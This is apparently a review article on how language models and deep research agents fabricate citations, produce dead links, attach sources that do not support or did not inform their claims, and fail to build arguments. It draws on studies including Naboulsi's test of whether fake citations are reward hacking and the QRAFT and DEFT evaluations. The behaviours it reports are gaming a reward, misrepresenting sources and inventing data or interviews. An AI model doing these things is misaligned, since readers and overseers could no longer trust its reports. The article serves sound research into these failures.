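An early warning came three days before the final version was due, when a department official emailed Deloitte a list of broken footnote links under the heading of formatting issues. Some only had a stray space in the address, but three led to missing pages. Apparently nobody was checking whether the cited works existed. After the journalist's enquiry, staff checked each reference and marked many "Review required", with notes such as "Unable to find". Deloitte delivered a corrected version in September 2025, and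 the department replaced that too on 3 February 2026, according to its page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

Deloitte said the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations. That may well be true, since much of the review rested on interviews and tests of the software. But if so, the invented books never supported the findings, and readers who thought they did were misled about how well founded the findings were.

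Similar cases have followed. A Deloitte healthcare report for a Canadian province cited fake studies under the names of real researchers (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*). In June 2026, KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents after several organisations objected that its claims about them were untrue (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). In November 2026, Accenture was accused of publishing as many as 15 fictitious citations and case studies (Cawley, 2026, *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations*). These cases show that invented references get past professional reviewers, but they don't measure how often models produce them.

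### Sources that do not exist

Kalai and colleagues explain why a model that lacks a fact tends to guess instead of abstaining. References might be a special case, because a fake one looks as good as a real one to anyone who doesn't look it up. If the people or programs that grade answers during training give higher scores to answers with references without checking the references, training could teach the model to invent them. That would be reward hacking, or scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is meant to measure.

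Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested this idea in a pre-registered study, with hypotheses and analysis fixed in public before data collection. The study's 900 questions were split equally between US federal case law, science and medicine. A third of the questions asked about well-known works, a third about real but obscure works cited 2 to 49 times, and a third about made-up works. Naboulsi checked each made-up title against four databases and rejected any that came close to a real one.

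Twelve open models answered from memory, without a search tool. They were versions of three base models (Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion), each at four stages of training:

1. The base model has had only pretraining.
2. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers.
3. Preference optimisation trains it towards the kind of answer that judges preferred.
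4. The last stage is the finished model. For the two Llama models it adds reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's final answer and rewards correct ones.

Each model answered every question under four prompts. One was the question alone, another asked for at least two academic citations, another told the model that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, and the last asked for a thorough answer, about as long as one with citations, without mentioning sources. Naboulsi checked the resulting 40,840 citations against databases, then had an LLM judge with web access look up those the databases did not confirm. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one invented citation.

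| Models | Question alone | Citations requested | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| After further training | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

The main result is the gap between the two changes, 39.5 − (−8.3) = 47.8 points. The models were the same in both columns, so the request alone produced the gap. It also appeared separately in law, science and medicine.

The upper row of the table is less impressive than it looks, because the base models mostly ignored the request, and a model that cites nothing can't invent a source. Only 5% of the OLMo 2 base model's answers contained any citation, against 76% for the finished version. When Naboulsi added three more models, one of them, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, did cite freely, and its rate of answers with invented citations rose from 48% to 72% on request. With all fifteen models, the gap was 41.5 points. The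 rise in the further-trained models, from 35% to 75%, was almost the same as before, so it is the more reliable result.

Longer answers have room for more citations, but length alone can't explain the rise. Among the further-trained models, 45.5% of answers contained an invented citation when the prompt asked for length without sources, compared with 73.8% when it asked for citations. Part of this 28.4-point difference comes from the number of citations. A request for sources raised the average from 0.9 citations per answer to 1.5, and under the counting rule each extra citation is another chance for the answer to fail. When Naboulsi held the number of citations constant for the fifteen models, the effect of the request shrank from a 6.8-fold increase in the odds to a 2.3-fold one.

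The prediction about training failed. Naboulsi reasoned that if models invent references only because they can't recall the right ones, they should behave similarly on obscure and nonexistent works, since they can't produce a correct reference for either. If training rewards references that merely look right, invention should grow fastest on obscure works, where a reference exists and the incentive to invent it is strongest. Invention did grow on obscure works, from 4.8% of answers for the base models to 56.7% at the last stage, but it grew about as steeply on well-known works. With twelve models, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting the expected difference. With fifteen, the chance was 83%, and the difference was slightly in the opposite direction.

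Naboulsi's answer to the title question is "possibly, but not proven". The study compares stages of training but never changes the reward, so it can't show that a reward caused anything. Instruction-following would also explain the results, because a model that has learned to follow instructions and is told to cite two sources will supply two whether or not it learned any in training. The prompt about length rules out wordiness as the cause, but not instruction-following.

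The timing of the increase is also evidence against reward hacking. Most of it came during supervised fine-tuning, which multiplied the odds of an invented citation by about 10. After preference optimisation the odds were 17 times the base level, and the last stage added nothing. Supervised fine-tuning has no reward to exploit, so the simplest explanation is that the models learned from the examples to write answers with references in them.

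In another experiment, Naboulsi trained a simple scoring program on the look of citations (their number, format, and how plausible the authors and journals seemed) but not on whether they existed. It scored the finished OLMo 2 model's answers above the base model's in 86% of pairs. Among pairs with equal numbers of citations, that figure fell to 52%, close to chance. A careless reward of this kind would favor answers with more citations, even if the fakes were not especially convincing.

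The percentages in this study are rough. Naboulsi tested the automatic check on 150 citations labelled by hand. Of the citations it flagged as invented, 78% were, and it flagged 78% of all the invented ones. No second person checked the labels. The models are also small or old by current standards, and none could search.

### Links that lead nowhere

Search should help, because a system that has opened a page can copy its address. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links in answers from ten commercial systems that have since been superseded. They counted a link as dead if the page returned an error or did not load. For each dead link, they checked whether the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, had ever saved a copy. A saved copy showed that the page had existed,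 and they classed links without one as hallucinated.

| System | Links | Dead | Dead and never archived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

Across the ten systems, 5% to 18% of links were dead and 3% to 13% had never been archived. Rao and colleagues call the second range a lower bound on invented addresses, which is doubtful. The count may miss some invented addresses, but it also includes real pages that the archive never saved.

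They also report that deep research agents invent a larger share of their links than models with ordinary search do, 10.7% against 4.8%. However, nearly three quarters of the agents' links came from Gemini, and OpenAI's agent did better than most of the ordinary search models. Two agents are too few to show that the multi-step design is the cause. It does seem to matter whether the address comes from a page that the system opened. None of the dead links from four OpenAI models with search had an archived copy, whereas we would expect some to have once worked if the models were passing on addresses from a slightly outdated index. These samples were small, between 296 and 402 links each.

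Three later models answered 2,177 questions written by experts in 32 fields. The share of their links that were dead was 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude's rate was 4% in mathematics and 17% in medicine.

Dead links are easy to repair. Rao and colleagues wrote a small program that tests an address and looks it up in the archive, and let the models call it while writing. The share of confirmed dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude and from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini. The much smaller GPT-5 nano called the program but often kept proposing links that the program had already flagged. The program could not determine whether 10% to 20% of the links were dead, usually because the site blocks automated visitors.

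A working link is only weak evidence that the cited page supports the sentence. When a model finds that a URL it cited is dead, it can substitute any page that loads, even one unrelated to the sentence.

### Real sources that do not back the sentence

Naboulsi had planned to count real works cited for claims they don't support, but the LLM judge never labeled a citation that way, so the study covers only invented sources. To find unsupported sentences, someone has to compare each one with the text of its source. The usual score, citation recall, is the share of sentences needing a citation whose cited sources support them.

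Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, measured citation recall in three open-source deep research systems that led a public ranking in May 2026. Nvidia's AI-Q reached 58.7%, MS-Agent 28.5% and TrajectoryKit 7.1%. These figures are low for systems whose main appeal is that they produce cited reports.

Each system divides the work among several agents, which are separate runs of a language model with their own tasks. Searchers condense web pages, researchers write notes with citations from the condensed material, and an orchestrator turns the notes into the final report. MS-Agent also has a reporter that drafts the chapters. A fact may therefore be rewritten three or four times, and its citation has to stay with it each time.

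Hirsch and colleagues test each agent only against the material it received. GPT-5 mini first collects every passage in the agent's input that supports a given sentence. If those passages don't fully support it, the agent has hallucinated. The test then drops the passages that came without a citation and checks whether the rest still fully support the sentence. Finally, it keeps only passages from sources the sentence cites and checks again. A sentence can fail at any of these checks, and the failures fall into four types.

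Suppose the orchestrator of the bus-lane article receives a note with three statements. Road deaths fell from 40 to 20 (police statistics). The lanes opened in November 2025 (transport notice). Deaths also halved in similar cities (no source given). It could then make these mistakes:

| Error | Sentence in the report |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | Injuries fell by a third (police statistics). |
| Uncited input reliance | Deaths also halved in similar cities (police statistics). |
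| Uncited output | The lanes opened in November 2025. |
| Insufficient citations | Deaths halved, but the lanes opened only in November 2025 (transport notice). |

Only the first sentence contains something that is not in the note. The other three agree with the note but do not give the reader the right source.

To check the automatic test, Hirsch and colleagues had graduate students classify 50 sentences from AI-Q. Two students judged each sentence and a third settled disagreements. The test gave the same label as the students 76% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.62 between the test and the students and 0.71 between the students themselves. The test therefore agreed with the students nearly as well as they agreed with each other, but 50 sentences from one system is a small basis for trusting it on the other two.

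#### One document or several

Agents that worked on one document at a time made few mistakes. Searchers that copied extracts made mistakes in 3.8% of cases in AI-Q and 6.4% in MS-Agent. Searchers that summarised a single page made mistakes in 0.9% of sentences in MS-Agent and 14.9% in TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model. AI-Q also has a searcher that summarises all the pages returned for a query together, and 62.0% of its sentences contained a mistake. Researcher agents, which combine material from several pages, made mistakes in 47% to 71% of their sentences.

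The pattern makes sense, because a model that combines facts from five pages into one paragraph has to keep track of which fact came from which page. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of combining pages, because the agents also differ in their underlying model and in their task, and copying an extract is easier than writing a summary. The study did not give one model the same pages first singly and then together.

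#### The agent that gets the blame

Hirsch and colleagues then traced errors backwards from the final report. For each unsupported sentence, they checked the orchestrator's work first. If it was sound, they checked the agent that had written the supporting passage, and kept working back until they found an error or reached a web page.

In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports traced to the orchestrator, 14.8% to the researchers and 0.4% to the searchers. The orchestrator accounted for most of the errors even though it got 31% of its sentences wrong and the researchers 71%, partly because many of the researchers' wrong sentences never reach the report.

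Another reason is that the tracing works backward and stops at the first fault it finds. If a researcher garbles a figure and the orchestrator then drops the citation, the tracing attributes the error only to the orchestrator. It also attributes the error to the orchestrator when the orchestrator uses a statement that an earlier agent left uncited. So the 84.7% shows where a last check would catch the most errors, but it probably overstates how many of them start with the orchestrator.

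The most common kind of error differed between systems. About 70% of the AI-Q orchestrator's errors were citation errors, and the rest were hallucinations. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of the errors in final reports were hallucinations, often a precise invented statistic attached to a real page that does not contain it. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that the strength of the model matters more than the division of labour, which the three systems largely share, but they did not test this by swapping the models.

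#### Two repairs

These results led to two small changes to AI-Q. One replaced the researchers' notes, the least reliable material in the system, with the original extracts from the pages that the notes cited. The other added a sentence to the orchestrator's instructions: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations." Hirsch and colleagues tested each change separately on 50 questions, measuring both recall and citation precision. Citation precision is the share of citations in a report that help support the sentence they are attached to.

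| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5 ± 3.9 | 87.6 ± 3.0 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7 ± 4.1 | 94.1 ± 2.0 | 52.4 ± 0.7 |
| Added instruction | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 91.0 ± 2.3 | 52.6 ± 0.6 |

Both changes raised recall by about 5 points without affecting the quality of the reports. The numbers after ± are standard errors, and they are 3 to 4 points for recall in each row, so a gain of 5 could be chance. The original system's score differed by almost 6 points between the first 20 questions and these 50. The rise in precision from using extracts is more convincing, and it fits the finding that extracts were the most reliable material. With either change, three in ten of the sentences that needed support still lacked it.

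### Sources that the model did not use

A document can support a sentence that cites it even if the model did not rely on that document to write the sentence. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the model also relied on the document to write the statement.

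Their example is the question "What is the capital of Germany?" A model receives one document stating that Berlin is the capital and another about Berlin's nightlife. If it answers "Berlin" because it read the first document, and cites that document, the citation is correct and faithful. If it already knew the answer and then looked for a document to support it, the same citation is correct but post-rationalised. The output is identical in both cases, and a reader would notice a problem only if the model cited the nightlife document.

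Some systems post-rationalise by design, writing the answer first and searching for sources afterwards. Deloitte's use of AI to complete citations for a report looks like a case of this, except that some of the sources were invented.

#### The planting probe

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalisation in models that cite as they write by planting words from a model's own answer in an unrelated document and checking whether the model then cited that document. They tried this on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to cite retrieved documents. The model cited the altered document in up to 57% of cases when it was one the model had previously received but not cited, and in 12% of cases when it was a random document.

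Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the probe on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control. It works as follows:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and ends each sentence with exactly one citation.
2. The experimenters copy four consecutive words from one of these sentences and add them to the end of a passage that the sentence did not cite. The passage it did cite stays where it was.
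3. The model answers the same question again from the altered passages.
4. A program finds the sentence in the new answer that best matches the old one and records whether it now cites the altered passage.

In one case, the model was asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and the model gave the same answer but cited that summary.

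A count of such cases isn't enough, because the model might have cited the altered passage anyway. The control measures how often it does so without the planted words, and the attributable rate is the difference:

> Attr = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

For the main version of the probe, the second term is zero by construction. Taking the four words out restores the original passages exactly, the model always picks its most probable token and so repeats its first answer, and in that answer the sentence did not cite this passage. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four sets of questions were:

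| Question set | Source of passages | Citation followed the words | Attributable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | Wikipedia | 52 of 371 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 29 of 319 | 9.1% |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 64 of 433 | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth | Web pages | 25 of 864 | 2.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan give a pooled rate of 10.7%. Their counts total 170 flagged sentences out of 1,987, or 8.6%, which is lower because RAGTruth supplies many sentences and few flags. They had not originally planned to pool the results, and the spread between the question sets is more informative. They don't know why the rate was so much lower for web pages than for Wikipedia.

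The control matters more in another version of the probe, in which the experimenters plant the words in a passage that the answer already cites for a different sentence. If the program counts any citation of that passage anywhere in the new answer, the rate is 79% to 90%. Without any planted words it is 100%, because the experimenters chose passages that the answer cited. The high rate therefore comes from how they chose the passages and is not evidence of post-rationalisation. Planting the words lowered it by 10 to 21 points.

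The gap between 14% here and 57% for Command R+ on the same family of questions is harder to interpret. Wallat and colleagues used a different model and prompt, let the model mark which words a citation belonged to, and counted only answers in which the planted words appeared. Any of these differences could have raised the rate.

#### Training on correct answers

Developers increasingly train search agents with RLVR, which rewards a correct final answer. Khan and Bhuyan asked whether this also makes citations more faithful. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three agents that other groups had trained from it. All four received the same five passages and could not search for more.

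None of the agents improved detectably. On NQ, for example, the three agents scored 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7%, compared with 14.0% for the original model. R-Search was slightly worse on all four question sets, and its 3-point difference on RAGTruth was larger than chance would explain. There was little reason to expect improvement, because the reward never depends on which passage a sentence cites.

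The result rules out only large improvements, because the experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 7 points or more, which would be half the original rate on NQ and more than the whole rate on RAGTruth. The agents also normally run several searches before answering, so the test did not match their training conditions. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 42% of the NQ questions, compared with 30% for the original model. It is still unknown whether agents cite more faithfully when they choose their own pages.

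#### Does a moved citation show that the source went unused?

The probe is useful because the original passage stays available, so a model's citation should change only if the model chooses citations by matching words rather than by citing the passage it learned the answer from. In the Joker example, the cartoon summary contributed nothing to the answer, which was the same before the words were added.

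However, Khan and Bhuyan themselves raise an innocent explanation. After the planting, the cartoon passage, which is about the Joker, contains the words "Heath Ledger plays the". The prompt told the model to answer from the passages, and it cited one that seems to contain the answer. A careless human might do the same. Khan and Bhuyan have not read through a sample of the flagged cases, which would show how often this explanation fits.

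The probe also misses the most ordinary kind of post-rationalisation. Suppose a model knows about Heath Ledger from training, writes the answer from memory, and then carefully picks the passage that best supports it. Planting four words elsewhere won't change its choice, so it passes, although it didn't use the source to write the answer. The 14% is a good measure of how easily stray words can pull a citation away from the right passage. But because a model can also fail the probe when it did use its source, the figure is neither an upper nor a lower limit on how many citations are post-rationalised.

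Wallat and colleagues describe a more direct condition, which they did not test. If a citation is faithful, changing the relevant fact in the cited document should change the answer, or at least the citation. For example, an experimenter could edit the passage about Ledger so that it names a different actor. If the model still answered "Heath Ledger" and cited the edited passage, its answer would not have come from that passage.

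A model may write a claim from memory and then look for a passage that supports it. For a single fact this often doesn't matter, because the reader can open the passage and find the support. It matters more when sources disagree, because the model will tend to find the passage that agrees with its claim and pass over the one that doesn't. If the claim is that bus lanes do nothing for road safety, the model may cite the survey of similar cities and leave out a study that found a benefit. Each citation would support its sentence, but the reader would never learn about the conflicting evidence.

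## Accurate facts that never become an argument

The bus-lane fact-check listed three accurate facts after the word "false" but never explained how they supported that verdict. To catch this defect, a reader has to expect an argument and notice that it is missing, which is part of a professional fact-checker's job.

For *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?*, Sahnan, Corney and colleagues (2026) interviewed four fact-checkers and built QRAFT, a system that writes whole fact-checking articles. Some of the team work at Full Fact, Newtral and Pagella Politica, fact-checking organisations in Britain, Spain and Italy. Fact-checkers then rated QRAFT's articles without knowing who or what had written them.

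### What fact-checkers want from an article

Above all, the four interviewees wanted an article to make clear what the claim means and how the evidence leads to the verdict. One said it has to convey "why the evidence contradicts the claim". They also wanted it to tell readers where the claim came from and what the speaker meant by it, and to link to public sources so that readers can check every argument. Some organisations also want it to explain why the claim was worth checking.

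When asked what might go wrong if a model wrote the article, all four interviewees brought up hallucination. One had seen models make up arguments for a verdict when the evidence clearly supported the opposite one. Another expected that a model, asked to explain a verdict, "would just give a summary of the evidence". He had already seen AI systems do this.

In the bus-lane case, a writer summarizing the sources would describe the police statistics, the transport notice and the national survey in turn, while a writer making an argument would start from the claim, use the opening date to test it, and leave out any document that had no bearing on it.

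### A planner, a writer and an editor

QRAFT receives a claim, its verdict and the documents that human fact-checkers consulted. It never has to decide whether the claim is true, so a weak article can't be blamed on a wrong verdict. Three agents share the work:

1. The planner reads each document separately and notes the points that bear on the claim and its verdict.
2. The planner arranges these notes into an outline, following a list of preferences that Sahnan and colleagues drew up from the interviews.
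3. The writer turns the outline into a draft. The planner compares the draft with the preferences and can revise the outline, for up to five rounds.
4. The editor asks the writer ten questions about unclear passages and then lists the changes it wants. The writer makes them, and the cycle repeats up to five times.

OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played the planner and the writer, and the larger GPT-4o played the editor. An article cost about six cents.

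Sahnan and colleagues ran QRAFT on 1,227 claims from fact-checking websites, including 240 picked for being neither simply true nor simply false. They compared it with GPT-4o-mini, given a plain prompt and the same material, and with an adapted version of Storm, a multi-agent system that writes Wikipedia-style articles.

QRAFT did best on most automatic measures. Its FActScore, which measures factual precision and here used the fact-checkers' own articles as the reference, was 0.83, compared with 0.74 for the plain prompt and 0.72 for Storm. The paper's text gives QRAFT an 11-point lead over the next-best method, but that is its lead over Storm, and its lead over the plain prompt is 9 points. About 1.29% of QRAFT's links pointed to pages outside the supplied evidence, compared with 2.30% for the plain prompt. QRAFT cited more than 90% of the available sources, while the plain prompt cited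 about 30%.

The plain prompt scored better than QRAFT (0.34 versus 0.30) on entailment, which measures how far the generated article and the expert's article support each other.

Sahnan and colleagues then removed parts of the system one at a time to find out what each contributed:

| Version | FActScore | Links outside the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Planner and writer only | 0.81 | 3.51% |
| … without the notes | 0.80 | 3.62% |
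| … without the outline | 0.79 | 3.33% |
| … without the preferences | 0.81 | no links at all |
| … without the planner's check | 0.81 | no links at all |
| Planner, writer and editor | 0.83 | 1.29% |
| … without the editor's questions | 0.81 | 1.94% |

No single part changes FActScore by more than two points. However, removing either the preferences or the planner's check made the writer name web pages by title without giving their addresses. The editor had the clearest effect, cutting the share of links outside the evidence by more than half. But that share varied erratically with the number of checks Sahnan and colleagues allowed the planner (4.17% with one, 7.03% with three, 3.51% with five and 4.04% with seven), so differences of a point or so are probably noise.

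None of this shows which part helps a model argue. FActScore checks statements one at a time, so it does not check the warrants that connect them. Sahnan and colleagues did not ask fact-checkers to rate the reduced versions.

### What the judge scored and what the fact-checkers scored

The study did measure argument directly, in two ways. An LLM judge, the open 7-billion-parameter model Prometheus 2, used a five-point scale to grade how each article presented its evidence, and the fact-checkers used nearly the same scale. An article scores 2 if it mostly summarises its sources, 3 if it mostly argues but merely summarises some of them, 4 if it argues with gaps in the logic, and 5 if its arguments are accurate.

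For each of 12 claims about climate change, the fact-checkers rated four articles, one each from the plain prompt, Storm and QRAFT, and the one a fact-checking organisation had published. They also rated publishability, where 3 means a usable first draft that saves time and 4 means an article that needs only some edits.

| Article written by | FActScore | Evidence, LLM judge | Evidence, fact-checkers | Publishability, fact-checkers |
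|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.74 | 4.11 | 3.62 | 3.16 |
| Storm | 0.72 | 4.32 | 3.29 | 2.00 |
| QRAFT | 0.83 | 4.56 | 3.45 | 3.25 |
| Human fact-checkers | – | – | 4.79 | 4.83 |

The judge scored QRAFT's evidence near the top of the scale. The fact-checkers scored it more than a point lower, slightly below the plain prompt and far below the human articles. QRAFT's nine extra points of factual precision apparently did not improve its argument.

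QRAFT's place behind the plain prompt doesn't mean much, though. The published averages are consistent with a single rating per article, with half points allowed. If each article did get one rating, QRAFT scored two points lower than the plain prompt on evidence, in total over twelve articles, and one point higher on publishability. The gaps to the human articles were 16 and 19 points, too large to be explained by one harsh rating.

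The comparison between 4.56 and 3.45 is also rough, because the judge graded articles on all 1,227 claims and the fact-checkers graded only those on the 12 about climate, which may be harder to explain than most. The results include no judge scores for the human articles, so it is unclear whether its scores would have reflected how much better they were. Still, the judge rated Storm's handling of evidence above the plain prompt's, while the fact-checkers rated it below. Sahnan and colleagues warn that LLM judges tend to favour text written by language models.

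QRAFT's score of 3.45 is higher than the 2 a pure summary would get, so the interviewee's prediction was too pessimistic, at least on average. Its articles contained arguments, but they only summarised some sources, and some steps in the arguments did not follow.

These ratings may not generalise. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024, and Sahnan and colleagues tested no model built for extended reasoning. The raters also seem to be the people who were interviewed, so some had already said what they expected to find. Hiding the authorship reduces this bias, but a professional may well recognise a published fact-check on a popular climate claim. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) reports that newer models' reasoning is still substantially worse than the accuracy of their verdicts suggests, which the next section discusses.

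Newsroom rules also affect the ratings. The human articles averaged 3.25 for explaining why the claim was worth checking, and QRAFT's averaged 3.75. The fact-checkers said that some organisations don't require this explanation. They also disagreed about evidence, since some newsrooms insist on official documents and others accept news reports. A rating therefore partly measures how closely an article follows the rules of the rater's newsroom. This should add noise more than it favours the human articles, which came from several organisations with different rules.

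### The missing step in the carbon dioxide article

When Sahnan and colleagues asked for the reasons behind the scores, the fact-checkers said that QRAFT found relevant data but failed to build arguments from it. They gave the example of an article about a claim that the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere is natural. QRAFT reported how much carbon dioxide comes from burning fossil fuels but did not explain what this has to do with the source of the gas in the atmosphere.

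Many readers could not fill in that step, and some would fill it in wrongly. Oceans, plants and soils release many times more carbon dioxide each year than people do. A reader who knows this could compare the two amounts and decide that the emissions figure proves the claim right. The figure counts against the claim only with a warrant such as this:

> Carbon dioxide that people add to the air stays there unless something removes it. If the air gains less each year than people add, nature as a whole must be removing carbon dioxide, so nature can't be the source of the increase.

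Writing out the warrant shows that it also needs the amount of carbon dioxide the air gains. People emit about 40 billion tonnes a year, and the amount in the air rises by about 20 billion. Oceans and land must therefore absorb about 20 billion tonnes more than they release. Their releases are huge but cause no net increase, because their uptake is even larger.

The argument also needs a qualifier, because showing that people caused the increase doesn't show how much of the total they added. The concentration was about 280 parts per million before industrialisation and is now about 425, so the increase is roughly a third of today's total. A good writer would concede that most of the carbon dioxide would be there without us, and then explain why the added third matters.

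QRAFT's emissions figure may well have been accurate and properly cited. If so, a sentence-by-sentence check would count it in the article's favour. A model could even report the emissions, the yearly gain and the natural uptake in three well-sourced paragraphs without doing the subtraction that connects them.

### Extra detail and repetition

The fact-checkers also found the longer articles too elaborate. Storm and QRAFT discussed the evidence thoroughly, but often included details that did not help explain why the claim was true or false. These details made the articles harder to read and the arguments harder to follow.

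Another complaint was that the generated articles tended to state the same information once for each source that contained it. Human fact-checkers usually make the point once and cite all the sources together, which is shorter and shows the reader how strong the support is. Storm's articles were the most repetitive, and QRAFT's were less so.

The share of available sources that an article cites may be a poor measure of its quality. QRAFT cited more than 90% of them, compared with 30% for the plain prompt, but the fact-checkers rated the plain prompt's use of evidence no lower. Making an argument involves choosing what to leave out, so an article that cites more of its sources can be worse.

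Repetition can get much worse in longer texts. In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) at the phone maker OPPO studied about 1,000 reports by deep research agents. One task asked for at least 10,000 words on AI-generated content in schools. The agent OpenManus presented the same UNESCO and OECD policy guidelines in its methods, results and discussion chapters, repeating the same points about teacher training, privacy and equity in slightly different words. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the agent recycled the guidelines because it could not carry out the surveys and interviews that would have filled those chapters. The minimum length probably made the repetition worse.

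### Findings that lose their context

Some of the generated articles that Sahnan and colleagues tested presented a finding as a general fact when the source had established it only under particular conditions. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) studied a closely related problem in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, which examines how AI tools handle a journalist's documents. They collected 300 documents about the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States, half news articles and most of the rest legal documents. They asked five questions, from very broad to very specific, of ChatGPT running on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google's NotebookLM, which cites passages from the documents it receives.

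They asked each question with 10, 100 and 300 documents, but ChatGPT accepted at most 100. Of the 40 answers, 12 contained at least one hallucination: 6 of Gemini's 15, 4 of ChatGPT's 10 and 2 of NotebookLM's 15.

In most of these errors, the tools added claims about the documents that the text did not support, for instance that an article was "written for a general audience". Few involved invented names or numbers. The tools also presented opinions as facts. They turned a senator's opinion at a hearing into a plain statement that TikTok is dangerous, and repeated worries quoted in a newspaper as their own. Sometimes a tool hedged with "is seen as" without saying who held that view.

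Reporting a quoted opinion as fact damages an argument more than it may seem to. Suppose a newspaper quotes the head of a transport authority as saying that the bus lanes have made the city safer, and an article reports that the lanes have made the city safer. The quotation is evidence of one official's opinion, and its weight depends on the assumption that the official knows the figures and has no reason to flatter the project. Readers of the article can't question that assumption because the article doesn't mention the official. A careless citation check might still pass the sentence, since the newspaper does contain those words.

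One author labelled all 40 answers, which covered a single topic, and 40 is too few to rank the tools. The tools also process documents differently, so we can't attribute NotebookLM's better result to its citations alone. Hagar and colleagues present their findings as a guide to the kinds of error that journalists will meet, which seems the right use for them.

A model can also apply a finding outside its original context. One task in Zhang and colleagues' study was to estimate the Chinese urban rail market for carbon contact strips, which carry current from the overhead line to a train. Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research assumed that metro trains replace the strips about six times a year, a rate it took from a 2017 report on high-speed trains. It also cited a 2023 paper about unusually fast wear on a metro line in Guangzhou, but did not use it to correct the estimate.

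The estimate depends on an unstated warrant, that metro trains wear out their strips about as fast as high-speed trains do. Anyone who wrote that warrant down would see that it needs checking, and the Guangzhou paper was the place to check it. Stating a warrant therefore helps the author as well as the reader.

### Invention and weak analysis in research reports

Zhang and colleagues also tried to count the ways in which deep research agents fail. They had five language models from different companies describe the failures in the reports and merged the descriptions. Human experts labelled samples in three rounds to settle the definitions. The result, a taxonomy called DEFT, has 14 kinds of failure. The ones that bear on argument are below, along with the two most common kinds overall:

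| Kind of failure | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| Content fabrication: plausible but invented methods, data or cases | 18.95% |
| Gathering too little outside information | 16.30% |
| Lack of analytical depth: surface logic in place of mechanisms | 11.09% |
| Deficient rigour: unverified or vague conclusions, stated too confidently | 4.31% |
| Repetitive padding | 2.51% |
| Analysis confined to part of the problem | 0.90% |

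Fabrication is the largest category. In one case, Moonshot's Kimi K2 wrote that investor Duan Yongping's family fund had an audited return of 30.2% a year from 2003 to 2023. Duan invests privately and does not generally publish such figures, so the number is almost certainly invented.

Lack of depth and deficient rigour together make up about 15% of the failures, not far behind fabrication. The agent MiroThinker had to assess how power-system technologies become commercial products and include a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with random inputs to show how uncertain the result is. Its report mentioned the simulation but did not give probability distributions, a description of the sampling or a range of results. Another agent, WebThinker, reported that networks of lending between banks have "small-world properties" as though it had worked this out from ten years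 of data, although researchers on financial networks have long known it.

The shares are hard to translate into everyday risk because they are shares of failures, so they don't tell us how many reports contained a fabrication or a weak analysis. Zhang and colleagues also set very demanding tasks. The task behind MiroThinker's report called for interviews with five to eight industry experts, which an agent that only searches the web cannot conduct. It could only admit this or invent the interviews, so fabrication probably accounts for a larger share of failures here than in ordinary uses such as summarising articles.

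The labels are uncertain too. Human experts agreed well with the labels that Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned, with a Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) of 0.82 for one agent's reports and 0.85 for another's. But these scores cover only whether a failure belonged to reasoning, retrieval or generation, so it is unclear how reliably anyone can tell the 14 kinds apart. For example, MiroThinker's missing simulation was labeled as lack of depth, but it could as easily count as fabrication.

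A later comparison by Yu and colleagues suggests that the mix of failures varies a lot between systems. They also looked for two failures of argument in the reports they checked for synthesis hallucination. The first, neglecting contradictions between sources or leaning too heavily on one source, appeared in 10 of the 100 reports from the agent that ran on GPT-5 and 23 of the 100 from the one that ran on Step-3.5-Flash. An agent that passes over conflicting evidence can't tell readers what would count against its conclusion. The second failure was drifting away from the user's question or instructions as material piled up. The GPT-5 agent invented far less than the other, but it drifted in 51 of its reports, compared with only 7 of the other agent's.

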